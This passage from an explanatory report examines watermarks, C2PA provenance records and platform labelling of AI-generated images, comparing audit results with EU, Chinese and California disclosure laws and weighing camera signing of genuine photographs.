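Here x is a pixel's original brightness (relative to the picture's average), w is the pattern's value at that pixel, α is the strength of the watermark, and y is the brightness viewers see. If α is 1, each pixel changes by one step on the usual 256-level scale, which is too little to notice.

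To look for the watermark, a detector multiplies each pixel's brightness by the pattern's value there and averages the products. In an unmarked picture the positive and negative products nearly cancel, leaving a chance error of about σ/√n, where σ is how much brightness varies across the picture and n is the number of pixels. In a marked picture the average is close to α.

In a portrait 1,024 pixels square with a σ of 50, the chance error is about 0.05, so a watermark with a strength of 1 is 20 times as large as the error. Cropping the portrait to 512 pixels square reduces that ratio to ten. At 110 pixels square, the size of an Instagram profile picture, it is only 2.2. A detector set to catch marks that weak would wrongly flag about 14 in every 1,000 unmarked pictures. Shrinking a picture does more damage than cropping it because shrinking also blurs the pattern.

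Commercial watermarks are more sophisticated and survive more editing, but small pictures still contain less data for a detector to analyze. The best-known commercial watermark is Google's SynthID. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Massin (2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Nvidia and OpenAI among the companies working with Google on its adoption.

Detecting a watermark shows that a picture or recording probably came from a system that uses it, but by itself may reveal little else. imgkey's *Hard bindings vs soft bindings* explains how C2PA combines a hash, which ties a record to an exact file, with a watermark or a fingerprint (a signature calculated from what the picture looks like), which can link the record to altered copies. If a copy has lost its record, software can use the watermark to look up a stored version of the record.

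### How a mark gets lost

Anyone can separate a portrait from its record without any skill. A screenshot is a new file that contains what was on the screen and none of the data stored in the original. Messaging apps and social media platforms usually compress and shrink pictures, which changes the file so that its hash no longer matches the record, and many apps discard the embedded data altogether. A platform can avoid the problem by reading the record at upload, before compressing the file.

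A watermark normally survives a screenshot and moderate compression. But someone who wants to remove it can keep altering the picture, and a public detector makes this easier by showing when the mark is gone. California's law therefore lets companies restrict access to their detectors to prevent misuse.

Companies have begun to offer detectors so that people can check pictures themselves. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, mentions a research demo that identifies images made with Meta AI. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, looked for detectors from thirteen companies. It found six and fooled five of them.

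### How much the platforms label

Indicator has twice tested whether platforms label generated content. In October 2025, it published 516 posts with generated images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them (33%). Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes the second test, done in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

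The table shows the share that each platform labelled in March. The last column gives the estimated chance that an unlabelled picture is generated, assuming a hypothetical feed where 20% of pictures are generated.

| Platform | Generated items labelled | Chance that an unlabelled picture is generated |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | 8% |
| Pinterest | 67% | 8% |
| YouTube | about 50% | 11% |
| TikTok | about a third | 14% |
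| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 18% |

The last column comes from this formula, where p is the share of pictures that are generated and r is the share of those that get a label:

chance = p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

On Instagram, a missing label would lower the chance that a picture is generated only from 20% to 18%. This assumes that every generated picture is equally likely to get a label. But when someone has removed the mark on purpose, the chance of a label is close to zero, so its absence is almost no evidence that the picture is real. It is therefore risky to treat unlabelled pictures as more trustworthy, as participants in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment apparently did.

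The results depended on the generator as well as the platform. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), a summary by the news industry's standards body, reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models. Instagram recognised some images from Meta AI, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta marks its images with different metadata, and Indicator found that they seemed to lack C2PA records, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. A file can therefore keep its mark and still get no label because the platform doesn't check for that kind of mark.

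The device used for the upload also made a difference. Results improved somewhat between the audits, as Google marked its files more consistently in March and every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share. But these tests should be easy to pass, because all the content came from large companies and nobody was trying to hide its origin.

AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates platforms, examined search results instead of posting test material. About half of the TikTok content with AI imagery had a label, compared with 23% on Instagram, though the Instagram figure is based on only 13 posts. These figures cover only AI imagery that the researchers recognised, so the most realistic pictures are the most likely to be missing.

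TikTok has labelled more than three billion videos, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content* (2026), but that total doesn't show how many it missed.

Viewers can also overlook a label that is present. Gulf News' *An AI wrote this (sort of)* reports that TikTok puts its label directly on the content. Meta's label appears beneath the user's name if AI made the whole post, but inside a menu if AI only enhanced it. YouTube normally puts its notice in the description panel and makes it more prominent for sensitive topics. None of the audits covered profile pictures, where a fake stranger's face is most likely to appear.

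### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Safer and more transparent AI*, 2026). It requires providers, the companies that offer AI systems, to put a machine-readable mark on generated images, audio, video and text. Deployers, the people and organisations that use these systems, must add a visible label to deepfakes and to some text on matters of public interest. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover.

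Under a late amendment, generators already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Indicator's audits and its test of detectors all took place before that deadline, so they can't show whether the duty is working.

Whether faces like those in Nightingale and Farid's experiments count as deepfakes depends on the definition. The European Commission defines a deepfake as content that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic. A cloned voice of a chief executive clearly qualifies. According to *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* (2026), law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, the user must label such content even without intending to deceive.

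A generated portrait of a woman who doesn't exist resembles no existing person, except by accident. On a plain reading of the AI Act, the generator must mark the portrait, but nobody has to tell the viewer that it was generated. This isn't certain, because the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes deepfakes more loosely, as images, videos or audio edited or generated with AI. The Act's definition of a deployer also leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

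A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. By 18 November 2026 it had 266 signatories, 103 of which had signed the section on marking (European Commission, 2026). They include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Resemble AI, which makes voice-cloning software. Adobe and ElevenLabs are not on the list. The law still applies to them, but they must show in some other way that their methods are adequate.

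The code calls for providers to use several layers of machine-readable marking, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). This is sensible because a watermark can survive a screenshot that destroys a provenance record, while the record gives more detail. Google signed the code but warned, in Massin's announcement, that "overlapping AI labels and legal disclosures" could confuse people. Google has an interest in lighter regulation, but its warning fits the evidence that people misread both labels and provenance records.

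### China

China has enforced its labelling rules since 1 September 2025, according to Caixin Global's *China enforces AI content labeling rules to curb misuse* (2025). The rules go further than the EU's because they require both a visible label and a hidden one, and they require the visible label whether or not the person shown exists.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) require services that generate content to add hidden identifiers to the file's metadata. If they let users download or copy the content, the exported file must also contain a visible label, so if a Chinese service had made ChatGPT's portrait, it would already be labeled before it reached a platform. Users who post generated content must declare it, as the law firm Loeb & Loeb notes in *China’s AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory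 National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). Platforms must verify and preserve the labels, according to the summary in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025).

The rules also forbid tampering with labels, but a visible label in the corner of a portrait is easy to crop out. Caixin Global reports that companies including DeepSeek, Douyin and Xiaohongshu have introduced watermarks, disclaimers or detection tools, though we can't tell from this how many generated pictures on Chinese platforms have a label.

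### California

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, and on 30 September the governor signed laws that rewrote much of it (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). One of them, SB 1000, applied immediately. It requires companies to put a hidden mark in any image, video or audio that their generators create, as far as this is technically feasible (CalMatters, 2026). The mark must give the company's name, the system and its version, the time, and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link. Companies must also provide a free tool for checking content.

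The earlier version of the law covered only generators with more than a million monthly users and required their makers to offer users the option of a visible label. SB 1000 removed both provisions, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). More generators therefore have to add hidden marks, but their makers no longer have to offer visible ones.

Viewers should start to see provenance information in 2027. From 1 January, platforms with more than two million monthly users must detect provenance data and clearly show whether it identifies the content as generated, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026). They must also avoid knowingly stripping the data, as far as feasible. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

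The table sums up what each law means for the portrait in December 2026.

| | Who must add a hidden mark | Whether the viewer must see a label |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The company that offers the generator | Yes if it resembles a real person, probably not if it doesn't |
| China | The service that generates the picture | Yes |
| California | The company that makes the generator | Not yet (large platforms must show the information from 1 January 2027) |

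### Live calls and people who want to deceive

Provenance records and labels work best with finished files. A live call has no file to sign, and an ordinary phone line has no place to put a record alongside the sound. A watermark could in principle travel with the sound, but phone networks compress speech, which could damage it. The victim's phone would also need a detector for that particular watermark.

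The laws also leave out most calls. California's definition of a large platform excludes telecommunications services. The EU requires AI agents and avatars to disclose that they are not human, and requires labels on cloned voices, which count as deepfakes, but a fraudster who is already breaking the law will ignore both rules. Calling back on a known number works even when the original call carries no label.

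Someone making fake portraits can avoid the marks in a similar way, by running an open-source generator on their own computer and deleting the code that adds them. StyleGAN2 dates from 2020, so many generated portraits were in circulation before any of these laws existed.

California's rules bar websites that host AI systems for others to use from offering systems that don't mark their output, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Under SB 1000, a company that learns that a licensee has disabled the marking has 72 hours to end the licence or order a correction, but it doesn't have to look for such cases. These rules may make unmarked generators harder to find, but they do little about copies people have already downloaded.

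Marks on generated content are therefore most useful where nobody is trying to deceive, or where someone passes on a fake without knowing it.

### Marking genuine pictures instead

The alternative is for cameras to attach a signed record to each photograph they take. Honest people would have a reason to keep the record, and a fraudster couldn't add one to a generated portrait without access to a trusted camera's key. If nearly all genuine photographs had a signed record, a picture without one would deserve suspicion.

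How much suspicion depends on coverage. If s is the share of genuine pictures with a valid record, and no generated picture has one, then:

chance that an unsigned picture is generated = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − s))

In the same invented feed, where 20% of pictures are generated, the chance that a picture without a provenance record is generated would be 22% if one in ten genuine pictures had a record, 33% if half did, and 71% if nine in ten did. Even in the last case, more than a quarter of the pictures without a record would show real people.

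Coverage on that scale is many years away. A few devices already sign their photographs, including Leica's M11-P camera and Google's Pixel 10 phone. The *California AI Transparency Act* will require manufacturers to build this feature into new cameras and phones from 1 January 2028, but people will keep using older ones, and existing photographs will stay unsigned. Some people may also not want to attach extra data to pictures of themselves.

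Compression and screenshots would remove the records of genuine photographs as easily as those of generated pictures, with worse consequences. A generated portrait that loses its record looks like any other unlabelled picture, but if people expect genuine photographs to have records, a real person whose photograph lost its record would look like a fake.

Signing is more useful now for people who can control how their pictures are published and expect others to challenge the pictures' authenticity. A news agency could use a signed original to answer a politician who dismisses real footage as a deepfake, without waiting for everyone else to adopt the system.

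Provenance records would help less with strangers' profile pictures, even if every camera signed its photographs. Someone could point a signing camera at a screen showing a generated portrait, and the camera would produce a valid record unless it could detect the screen. A romance scammer could also use stolen photographs of a real person. The records would then be accurate, but the victim would still be writing to someone other than the person pictured.
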